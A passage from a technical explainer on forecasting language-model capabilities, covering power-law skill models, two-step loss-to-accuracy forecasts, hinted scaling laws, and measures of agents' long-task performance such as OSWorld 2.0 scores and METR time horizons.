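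$$L(n) = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(1+\alpha)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The approximation replaces the sum over the missing skills with an integral. If the number of skills is proportional to the number of parameters, the result is the scaling law from the first section, with exponent α and floor a.

With α = 0.5, b = 4 and a = 1, the sum gives these values:

| Skills learned | Share of tokens whose skill is missing | Average loss | Fall in average loss from the next skill |
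|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.7% | 2.85 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 23.6% | 1.71 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 7.6% | 1.23 | 0.0011 |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 1.07 | 0.00004 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of skills learned divides the loss above the floor by about three, close to the square root of ten that the power law requires. When the network learns its 101st skill, the loss on the tokens that need it drops from 4 to 1. But only about one token in 2,700 needs that skill, so the average loss falls by just 0.0011. On a chart of the average, only the drops from the first few skills would be visible.

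The total looks smooth because the steps are many, small and spread out. If all the tokens depended on just ten equally common skills, each new skill would lower the average by 0.3, and the curve would look like a staircase. Modular addition is more extreme still, because Nanda and colleagues' network solves the whole task with one mechanism, so there are no other skills to smooth out the drop. Likewise, average accuracy on a multiple-choice test rises gradually because the crossing points are widely spread.

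Zhao and Ren derive a similar result for the amount of training data. In their model, a network learns a feature the first time it appears. If feature r appears in each example with a probability proportional to r^(−ζ), where ζ is now an exponent, and missing it adds an amount proportional to r^(−β) to the loss, the expected loss from features not yet seen after D examples is proportional to

$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\,(1-q_r)^D \;\sim\; D^{-(\beta-1)/\zeta}$$

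where q_r is the probability of feature r. If a feature's weight in the loss is proportional to its frequency, as in the skills example, then β and ζ both equal 1 + α, and the exponent is α/(1 + α). With α = 0.5 this is one third. Ten times as much data therefore cuts the excess loss by a little more than half, while ten times as many skills cuts it by about two thirds.

Zhao and Ren note that their calculation assumes one observation is enough to learn a feature, and that noisy data would require a richer model. If a network instead learns each feature gradually, over many examples, the average loss can still follow a power law. Such a power law is therefore weak evidence for all-or-nothing skills. Michaud and colleagues confirmed their prediction on artificial datasets, but for language models they found only tentative evidence that the frequencies of skills follow the required law.

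### Looking below the average

Detecting sudden learning that an average hides requires looking at the losses on individual examples or groups of examples. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2025) argue that sudden changes are common during training but that the total loss hides them. They grouped examples whose losses changed in similar ways and, in both synthetic arithmetic and natural language, found groups whose losses changed suddenly while the total loss stayed smooth.

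Because the loss on an example is continuous, exact match and small test sets cannot have produced these changes. The choice of groups can still mislead. If the loss on each of 10,000 examples varies between two snapshots only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the 100 examples whose losses fall most will show an average fall of about 1.3, although the network has learned nothing. As with Wu and Lo's sorting of questions, it would help to check the groups separately, either on another training run or on new examples of the same kind. It also helps if the examples in a group share a feature that a person can recognise, such as sums that require carrying a digit.

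Without such checks, a smooth average loss curve doesn't show whether the loss on individual tokens fell smoothly. In the example with power-law skills, the average loss falls from 1.71 to 1.23 as the network goes from 10 skills to 100. For 16% of the tokens, the loss drops from 4 to 1 when the network learns the relevant skill, and the loss on the other 84% does not change. A second network could produce the same average curve by improving slightly on every token at each step. Someone who needs one particular skill would get steady improvement from the second network, but none from the first until it learned that skill.

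## Forecasting benchmark scores from smoother quantities

A developer planning a large model would like to know its benchmark scores before paying to train it. Small models' scores may be too close to zero or chance to extrapolate, even when the models' loss follows a clear trend. Many forecasters therefore first predict the large model's loss from its size and training data, then use a second curve to convert that loss into a score.

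Some early forecasts predicted performance directly from model size, data or compute, without using loss as an intermediate step. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, list among them OpenAI's 2023 prediction of GPT-4's pass rate on coding problems, which was based on the results of smaller models.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, put a loss in between. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found that the average error rate over a set of tasks follows

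$$\text{error}(L) = \varepsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

where L is the loss on general web text and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. If ε and k are both 1 and γ is the length of the answer, this is one minus the exact-match score from the earlier section.

Using a twentieth of the compute needed to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model, researchers predicted its average error on 17 tasks to within 0.05% of the true value. For models trained on two other datasets, the forecasts were off by 0.14% and 2.9%. Forecasts for single tasks were much less accurate. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible ending to a short description, the predicted error rates were off by 26% to 82%, depending on the training dataset. The average can still be accurate because forecasts that are too high on some tasks offset forecasts that are too low on others.

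Gadre and colleagues also chose tasks that suit the method. They started with 46 and kept those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance. This excluded tasks on which only larger models score that well. The forecast also depended on one fairly large model, with 1.4 billion parameters, which accounted for about nine-tenths of the compute behind it. When they left this model out of the second fit, the error on the 17-task average rose from 0.05% to 10.6%.

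### A ladder of small models

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, forecast individual benchmarks. They used a separate loss for each one, the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes the result depend less on how a model splits text. Their first step is

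$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that comes from limited size, the second is the loss that comes from limited data, and E is the floor. Their second step is an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{accuracy}(L) = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}}$$

Here a is negative, so b is the highest possible accuracy and b + a is the accuracy at very high loss, which is close to that of guessing. L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, and k sets the steepness.

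On MMLU, for example, the fitted constants give a loss of 0.21 + 0.09 + 0.45 = 0.75 for a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 3.95 trillion training tokens. The second curve, with a = −0.74, b = 1.00, k = 4.83 and L₀ = 0.62, converts this loss into an accuracy of about 51%. The real model scored about 49%, and Bhagia and colleagues' own forecast was off by 0.6 points. They print the exponents to two decimal places, and that rounding alone can change the calculated accuracy by up to about 3 points.

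The "ladder" consists of 16 models, one for each combination of four sizes (190 million to 1.3 billion parameters) and four amounts of training text (20 to 200 tokens per parameter). The targets were two OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, trained on the same mixture of data. Training the ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual unit of training compute), less than 1% of what the two targets took together.

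Bhagia and colleagues fit the second curve to about 1,400 snapshots of the ladder models taken during training. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy, partly because the ladder models were too weak on some tasks to show where the top of the curve lies.

| Benchmark | Questions | Error, 7-billion model (points) | Error, 13-billion model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
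| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The average error is about 4 points for each target. On both ARC benchmarks, the first step predicted too high a loss, so the second predicted too low an accuracy. The fitted constants suggest that the first step underestimated how much increasing model size would reduce loss. On ARC Challenge, its formula attributes only about 0.04 of the largest ladder model's loss to its size, which leaves little room for larger models to improve.

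Bhagia and colleagues looked for a way to tell in advance when a forecast would be inaccurate. For ten tasks, they measured how much a small model's loss fluctuated over its last ten snapshots. These fluctuations correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with the second step's error on the 7-billion-parameter model. But the correlation depends heavily on Winogrande, a noisy benchmark that they had left out of the main results. Without Winogrande, the correlation calculated from their figures is only about 0.33.

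They also tried the loss on C4, a large collection of web text, instead of the loss on each benchmark's answers. This reduced the average error to 2.2 points for the smaller target and 3.2 for the larger. They still recommend the loss on the benchmark's answers, which did better on the two largest benchmarks and should carry over better to tasks unlike web text. A forecaster would have to choose between the two losses before seeing the large model's results.

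All these forecasts are for tests in which the evaluator ranks the answer options by the likelihood the model assigns to their text. When the model has to pick a letter instead, the ladder models score no better than chance, so Bhagia and colleagues could not fit the second curve to them. They fitted it to snapshots of the target models themselves, which meant waiting until the smaller target was about half trained and the larger about a quarter trained. The resulting MMLU forecasts were within half a point of the actual scores, but they were available only after much of the training was done.

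### Why the second step magnifies errors

A small error in the predicted loss can become a large error in accuracy. Suppose that

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10x}}$$

where x is how far the loss has fallen past the midpoint. This table shows the effect of an error of 0.05 in the predicted loss.

| True accuracy | Forecast if the loss is 0.05 too high | Forecast if the loss is 0.05 too low |
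|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 6% | 15% |
| 50% | 38% | 62% |
| 90% | 85% | 94% |

The error moves the forecast by 12 points where accuracy is 50%, but by about half a point where accuracy is 1%. The slope of the curve is 10 × accuracy × (1 − accuracy), so forecasts are least reliable where the score rises fastest.

Real curves can be about this steep. With Bhagia and colleagues' constants for HellaSwag, an error of 0.05 in the predicted loss can change the predicted accuracy by almost 12 points, compared with about 4.5 on MMLU. Their HellaSwag forecasts were good because the first step predicted the loss to within about 1% or less.

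The effect was more extreme when they replaced the loss on the correct answer with a measure that also counts the probability on wrong options. On PIQA, which has two options per question, this measure is 0.69 for a model that guesses and 0.65 for one that scores 83%. An error of 0.6% in the measure became an error of 2.9% in the forecast accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter model. On MMLU, forecasts based on this measure missed by 9 and 10 points. The measure captures more of what determines accuracy than the loss on the correct answer does, and it made the second step more accurate on average. But because its range is narrow, small errors in the first step lead to large errors in the accuracy forecast.

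On the flat part of the curve, by contrast, errors in loss hardly affect the score. For the same reason, scores there are of little use for predicting the rest of the curve. In this invented example, two S-shaped curves run from 0 to 100% and differ in midpoint and steepness.

| Loss | Midpoint 0.5, steepness 10 | Midpoint 0.3, steepness 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.09% | 0.18% |
| 1.1 | 0.25% | 0.37% |
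| 1.0 | 0.67% | 0.74% |
| 0.4 | 73% | 33% |

Suppose the three small models have losses of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, and the large model will have a loss of 0.4. On a test of 200 questions, the standard error at an accuracy of 0.7% is about 0.6 percentage points, several times the difference between the curves in any of the first three rows. So a forecaster who predicted the large model's loss perfectly still might not know whether to expect an accuracy of 33% or 73%.

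### Tasks without a simple trend

The two-step method also assumes that accuracy follows one regular curve as loss falls. Lourie and colleagues checked this on the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had started with, and found a close fit to a linear law in 18 of them (39%). "Linear" here means that performance follows a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential.

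They judged the fit by sorting the tasks into six groups by the shape of the plot, and give no numerical cut-off. Besides the predictable tasks, the groups were tasks on which larger models did worse, tasks on which performance changed direction, very noisy tasks and tasks with no trend. The sixth group is the "breakthrough" tasks, which an S-shaped curve describes better than a straight line.

The 39% is therefore not the success rate of two-step forecasts. Bhagia and colleagues' second step is an S-shaped curve, so it could fit the breakthrough tasks if the small models were already past its flat part. The 46 tasks also include the tasks that Gadre and colleagues dropped because small models scored near chance. A different set of tasks or larger models could give a different percentage.

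Lourie and colleagues' other finding, that small changes in set-up can change the trend itself, may matter more to a forecaster. They compared the results of Gadre and colleagues with those of *DataDecide* on ten tasks that both used. On CommonsenseQA, performance changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean trend in *DataDecide*'s. The two teams had used different prompts, network designs and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, *DataDecide*'s results showed no trend, apparently because the models' losses covered too narrow a range.

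The text used to measure the loss matters too. Lourie and colleagues used CoQA, a question-answering task, to compare models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. The RedPajama models seemed to reach good performance sooner when the loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did when it was measured on program code. Each model's task score was the same in both comparisons, and only the loss on the horizontal axis changed.

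The first step can also fail. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied how well the losses of very small models predict those of larger ones. They found that the results depend most on hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they could see no scaling law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

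Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the hyperparameter combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who picks combinations at random needs to try 37 at the smaller size for a 95% chance of finding at least one that good, but only 10 at the larger size. If the small models are badly tuned and the large ones are well tuned, the small models' losses will be too high and the scaling curve will look steeper than it is.

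Long extrapolations were unreliable even with good tuning. The 2026 study fitted the law several times to independent samples, each with 128 runs at four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes, because the estimates of the floor under the loss varied widely. A two-step forecast based on such a fit would carry this uncertainty into the second curve.

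### Giving small models part of the solution

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, address the flat part of the curve by making the benchmark easier. They give small models help with each problem and measure how accuracy changes with the amount of help, which they call the hint level, H. At H = 0 the benchmark is unchanged. They tried three ways of helping:

- Truncation: the prompt includes the first part of a worked solution. At H = 0.4, the model sees the first 40%.
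- Masking: the prompt includes the whole solution, but with a random selection of words hidden. At H = 0.4, the model sees 40% of the words.
- Logit mixing: a stronger "teacher" model influences each token that the small model writes.

For the first two, the researchers removed the final answer from the solutions so that the model could not copy it. The third works with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. The combined score of a token is

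$$s = z_{\text{model}} + H\,z_{\text{teacher}}$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The small model gives the right one a logit of 0 and the wrong one a logit of 2, while the teacher gives them 3 and 0. If the model samples directly from the resulting probabilities, it picks the right token 12% of the time at H = 0, 38% at H = 0.5 and 73% at H = 1.

van Adrichem and colleagues found that accuracy rises smoothly with the hint level, even in models that score almost zero without help. More help also has much the same effect as a larger model. They describe both effects with one formula:

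$$\text{accuracy}(C,H) = \max\!\left(F,\; b + \frac{A-b}{1+e^{-(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)}}\right)$$

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute or of the number of parameters. F is a minimum score, b and A are the lower and upper ends of the S-shaped curve, and the three β values are fitted constants. Increasing H by one unit has the same effect as β₂/β₁ tenfold increases in scale.

In this invented example, F and b are 0, A is 1, β₁ is 1.7 and β₂ is 8.5, so raising the hint level by 0.2 has the same effect as increasing compute tenfold.

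| Training compute (FLOP) | H = 0 | H = 0.3 | H = 0.6 | H = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 15% |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.05% | 0.6% | 7% | 50% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.3% | 3% | 30% | 85% |

Without hints, all three models would score about zero on a test of ordinary size. With H = 0.9, their scores of 15%, 50% and 85% show how fast they improve with scale, and the differences between columns show how much the hints help. The forecaster can then estimate all the constants and set H back to 0. A model trained with 10²³ FLOP is three tenfold increases in compute beyond the last row, which has the same effect as raising the hint level by 0.6, so it should score 30% without hints.

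This works only if hints and scale are interchangeable at a constant rate. van Adrichem and colleagues found that this roughly held on most of their charts, with the largest deviations near the bottom of the range. Truncation has little effect until the model sees most of the solution, so equal steps in H do not always help equally.

### The GSM8K forecast

The main test used Delphi, a family of openly available models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. The largest model solved 25.9% of the GSM8K school maths problems in the test, while every model trained with less than 10²² FLOP scored 2% or less. For logit mixing, the teacher was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the worked solution in its prompt.

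Van Adrichem and colleagues predicted the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points, using only models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of the target's compute. They also fitted a standard law, an S-shaped curve, to the scores the same models got without hints, and its prediction was 13 points too low. When they added models of up to 10²² FLOP, it was still 12 points too low.

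They repeated the hinted forecast with nine different sets of small models. The average error was 3.3 points. The largest error, 6.6 points, occurred when the fitted models had at most 0.03% of the target's compute. The low average error depended on training several models with different seeds for most compute levels and averaging their scores. With only the original seed at each level, the average error rose to 10.2 points. The target was the only model at 10²³ FLOP, so some of the remaining error could be due to chance in its training.

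Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried a two-step forecast on this ladder, predicting the loss on the worked solutions and then the benchmark score from that loss. When they fitted both steps to small models, the scores available for the second step were all near zero, so the forecasts stayed close to zero, 16 to 24 points too low. Adding results from stronger outside models gave a good curve for the second step, but errors in the predicted loss still made the forecasts poor. A developer training the most capable model yet would have no stronger models to add.

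### How general the result is

van Adrichem and colleagues also tested four families of models that had already gone through further training to follow instructions: Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3. The benchmarks were AIME and part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. Across these families and Delphi, hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 percentage points to 4.3.

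Part of that gap arises because the standard law can fail badly. From two small Qwen2.5 models that scored near zero on AIME, it predicted almost 100% for the largest model, which scored 12%. The forecast using hints from the same two models was off by 3 points. In the main comparison, hints gave the better prediction for the largest model in 17 of the 19 forecasts.

These 19 forecasts average the results of truncation and masking. On Delphi, forecasts from masking alone were too low and those from truncation alone were too high, both substantially so once the target had more than ten times the compute of the fitted models. The average did well because the two errors partly cancelled, which may not happen on another benchmark.

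The choice of benchmarks and model families also limits what the results show. For the main comparison, van Adrichem and colleagues excluded benchmark-family pairs in which every model scored above zero. They also excluded pairs in which every model scored zero without hints, because they considered the forecast trivial. This left Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 on AIME, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, and Delphi on GSM8K. They show other pairs in an appendix but do not say clearly whether the median includes them.

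Leaving out the all-zero pairs requires knowing the largest model's score. A forecaster who sees a row of zeros does not know whether the next model will also score zero. The main comparison includes only pairs in which a rise occurred, so it cannot show how often a method would falsely predict one.

Truncation and masking also require a correct worked solution to every problem. GSM8K comes with solutions, but the researchers generated them for the other two benchmarks with some of the strongest models available. They kept 176 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, partly because they needed a correct generated solution for each one. People would have to write the solutions to problems that no model can yet solve.

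Logit mixing needs a teacher that is better at the task and uses the same tokenizer. It can also misrank models that differ in confidence. On AIME, small Qwen2.5 models sometimes scored higher than large ones at the same hint level because they were less confident, so the teacher's logits determined the output more often. Rescaling the teacher's logits largely fixed this and reduced the forecast error from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but the researchers chose that correction after seeing the problem.

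### What makes a hint informative

Making a test easier does not by itself help a forecaster. Suppose an evaluator simply hands the model the right answer with probability H. Its accuracy is then

$$H + (1 - H) \times \text{accuracy without help}$$

At H = 0.5, every model that never succeeds alone scores 50%, however close it is to solving the problems. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove that such hints add nothing to what the unaided scores show. Among models that fail alone, a useful hint must help the stronger ones more than the weaker ones.

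They tested this by ranking seven models whose accuracy on AIME ranged from 0.06% to 0.81%. They measured agreement with the true order by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. With one answer per problem, hints raised τ by 0.33, which is equivalent to putting three or four more of the 21 pairs in the right order. Without hints, an evaluator needed about five answers per problem to do as well.

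Ranking the models by their loss on the worked solutions gave a τ (0 is chance) of 0.33 on AIME and, for a similar set of models, −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam. These models came from different families, so their losses are harder to compare than losses within one ladder. Still, a continuous score with no sampling noise can be almost useless for telling which model is more likely to solve a problem.

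*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace, Klein and Levine, 2024) proposed fine-tuning as another way to reveal an ability earlier. As van Adrichem and colleagues describe the method, it trains models further on varying amounts of data from the task and fits a law as a function of that amount. The amount of task data plays the same role as the hint level, and the forecast is again for the original benchmark.

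Fine-tuning needs examples of the task and a separate training run for each amount of data, whereas hints leave the model unchanged. Fine-tuning may help more when small models fail because they have not learned the answer format, since they could learn it from a few examples. But a fine-tuned model's score depends on both its ability before fine-tuning and how quickly it learns, and these may not improve at the same rate as models grow.

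### The uncertainty that remains

Hints, fine-tuning and repeated sampling (as in PassUntil) all reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only scores of zero. Where small models already do better than guessing, two-step forecasts can reduce a different uncertainty by using an intermediate loss to separate the effects of size and data from the shape of the accuracy curve. This loss leaves out the probability that models assign to wrong options. Forecasters can choose a measure that includes it, but Bhagia and colleagues found that this led to larger errors on some tasks.

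None of these methods can predict how chance will affect a single large run, or rule out a change in the trend beyond the models used for the fit. If larger models solve a problem by a method that small models never use, even when given hints, the small models' hinted scores measure the wrong method. The forecaster can test for this only by training a model of intermediate size and comparing its score with the prediction.

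## Long tasks: partial credit, completion and task length

Most of the tests in the earlier sections end with a short answer. AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, can take hundreds of steps in a single attempt. Evaluators can score an attempt by the share of the work the agent completes or by whether it finishes the whole task. With results from many tasks, they can also estimate the length of task that an agent completes at a given success rate, such as 50%. The same improvement can look slow on one of these measures and very fast on another.

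### Two scores from the same runs

OSWorld 2.0 is a set of 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts and emails. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026), who introduced the benchmark in *OSWorld 2.0*, compare the state of the computer at the end of each run with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average. This gives each task i a score sᵢ between 0 and 1. *RSIAgent* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, writes the two summary scores for N tasks as

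$$\text{partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad \text{binary} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[s_i = 1]$$

In the June 2026 paper, the best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. The completed tasks contributed 20.6 points to the partial score and the rest contributed 34.2, so the agent earned about 43% of the available credit on the tasks it did not complete.

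Its errors must have clustered in some tasks, because if it had met each of 27 checkpoints independently with probability 0.548, it would have completed about one task in 11 million.

The two scores can also rank agents differently. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, a difference of five or six tasks. But their partial scores were nearly equal, at 48.9% and 49.5%, because GPT-5.5 got further on the tasks it left unfinished.

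In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This is a partial score, so the closest June figure is the partial score of 54.8%. Comparing it with June's completion rate of 20.6% would wrongly suggest that agents went from finishing a fifth of the tasks to nearly three-quarters in three months. Even the comparison between partial scores is unsound, because OpenAI used a later release of the benchmark and only the tasks that work without internet access, of which there are 82 according to *RSIAgent*. On the same release and subset, OpenAI lists 65.7% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5, so the gain over OpenAI's previous model is about 7 points.

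OpenAI gives no completion rate for Astra. The rate can't be higher than Astra's partial-credit score of 72.6%, because every completed task earns full credit, but it could be much lower. If Astra earned 43% of the credit on its unfinished tasks, as Opus 4.8 did in June, it completed 52% of all tasks. If it earned 60% on them, it completed 32%.

The partial score also hides how much task length matters. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes, though partial scores stayed high. But there may be too few of these long tasks to show that the true completion rate is zero.

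### The same risk at every step

A simple model connects the three kinds of score. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the task. It then finishes n steps with probability pⁿ, as in the exact-match formula. Setting this to one half and taking logarithms gives the length of task that the agent finishes half the time:

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

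The approximation holds when p is close to 1.

| Reliability per step | Average share of a 100-step task done before the first error | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Steps finished 80% of the time | Steps finished half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | 0.6% | 4 | 14 |
| 99% | 63% | 37% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.5% | 78% | 61% | 45 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 90% | 223 | 693 |

If an agent's reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, the length of the tasks it finishes half the time grows tenfold. Halving the error rate per step doubles this length. If the error rate halved every year, a chart of reliability per step would soon look flat, while a chart of task length would show exponential growth.

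Sinha and colleagues made this argument in 2025, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They then tested models on long, simple tasks, supplying the plan and all the necessary knowledge. Accuracy per step fell as the tasks went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their input contained their own earlier mistakes. Making the models larger did not remove this effect, but letting them reason before each answer reduced it. So the risk of an error can change during a task, even when the steps are all alike.

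### A 32-step test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never completed all 32. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts.

Suppose an agent takes the steps in order, has the same chance of failing at each one, and stops at its first failure. If it completes 16 steps on average, its success rate per step is about 95.3%. With an average of 22, the success rate is about 97.6%. The error rate per step roughly halves, and the expected share of finished runs rises from 22% to 46%. The same improvement is therefore a gain of about 2 points in reliability per step, 6 more steps on average, or roughly a doubling of the completion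 rate.

The observed completion rates, 0 and 3 out of 10, are both lower than the model predicts, but ten runs are too few to reject it. An agent that finishes 22% of the time would fail all ten runs about 8% of the time. Completion rates alone also leave the difference between the two AI models uncertain. If they were equally good and 3 of their 20 runs succeeded, all three would belong to Mythos Preview about 11% of the time.

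The average number of steps uses more of the data, but completed runs strongly affect it. Mythos Preview's three completed runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6's average of 16.

A run can also end without a fatal mistake because the agent uses up its budget. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt and found that Mythos Preview's performance was still improving with more tokens at that limit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a later test in which a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 finished 3.

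### METR's time horizon

Steps are hard to compare across kinds of task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed on half of its attempts. The horizon does not measure how long an agent can work without help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

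The Time Horizon 1.1 suite has about 230 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR paid skilled people to attempt the task and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest, it estimated the length. An agent attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

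$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the exponent is zero and the success rate is one half. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives

$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The horizon depends on results for tasks of all lengths, not only those near the horizon. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but had an estimated 50% horizon of 59 minutes. It had failed every task lasting two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down.

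### Testing the constant-risk model

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that a constant risk of failure could explain METR's early results. In his version, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person, so its success rate has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. The 50% horizon is one half-life, and the model fixes its ratio to the 80% horizon for every agent:

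$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.8} \approx 3.1$$

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original suite, a ratio of nearly 11. Part of this ratio came from a mistake in the fitting method, which penalised steep curves. After correcting the mistake, METR (2026) explained that the penalty had lowered 80% horizons generally and raised the 50% horizons of strong models.

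The correction did not remove the discrepancy. Claude Opus 4.6 had a corrected 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a ratio of about 10. This table compares METR's curve for that model with a constant-risk curve that has the same 50% horizon.

| Task length | METR's fitted curve | Constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 99% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% | 93% |
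| 4 hours | 66% | 79% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 25% |

METR's curve is much flatter, with more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones. Some of the flatness comes from occasional failures on very easy tasks. The fitting method gives heavy weight to failures that are very unlikely under the curve, so a few can flatten the whole curve. To measure the effect, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours, which brings the ratio between them below 4.5.

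Errors in the estimated task lengths also flatten the curve, because each part of it then includes tasks that are really shorter or longer. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. A rough correction for this noise gives Opus 4.6 horizons of 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 6. A version with one slope for all models, which best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks, gives a ratio of about 5. The size of the discrepancy therefore depends a good deal on the fit, but all of these ratios are well above 3.1.

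### Tasks of uneven difficulty

Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, and this alone can produce a high ratio. Suppose a test has equal numbers of three kinds of task, on which an agent has half-lives of 20 minutes, 4 hours and 48 hours. Within each kind, the risk of failure is constant. The agent's average success rate is 80% at a length of 22 minutes and 50% at about 3 hours 28 minutes, so the ratio of the two lengths is 9.5. At the longer length, the agent almost always fails the first kind, but completes 55% of the second and 95% of the third.

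METR's results for GPT-5 look much like this. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been 50% on every task, it would have succeeded in six out of six attempts on fewer than 2% of them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks, and its results also depart from constant risk. In October 2026 the success rate was 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Under constant risk, doubling the length squares the success rate, so 46% should fall to about 21%. In March the rates were 23% and 13%, while constant risk would give 5% for the longer tasks. Success rates also differ by kind of task, with 79% for monitoring training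 runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

Another possibility is that the risk falls as a task goes on, for example because most fatal mistakes happen while the agent is working out what to do. METR tried a curve that allows for this, the Weibull survival curve, which Gus Hamilton had earlier fitted to its data:

$$\text{success rate} = e^{-(t/\tau)^k}$$

Here τ sets the time scale. When k = 1, the risk of failure is constant throughout the task, and when k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is 3.1 raised to the power 1/k. For Opus 4.6, METR's noise-corrected Weibull estimates of these horizons are 6 hours 49 minutes and 1 hour 14 minutes, so k is about 0.66.

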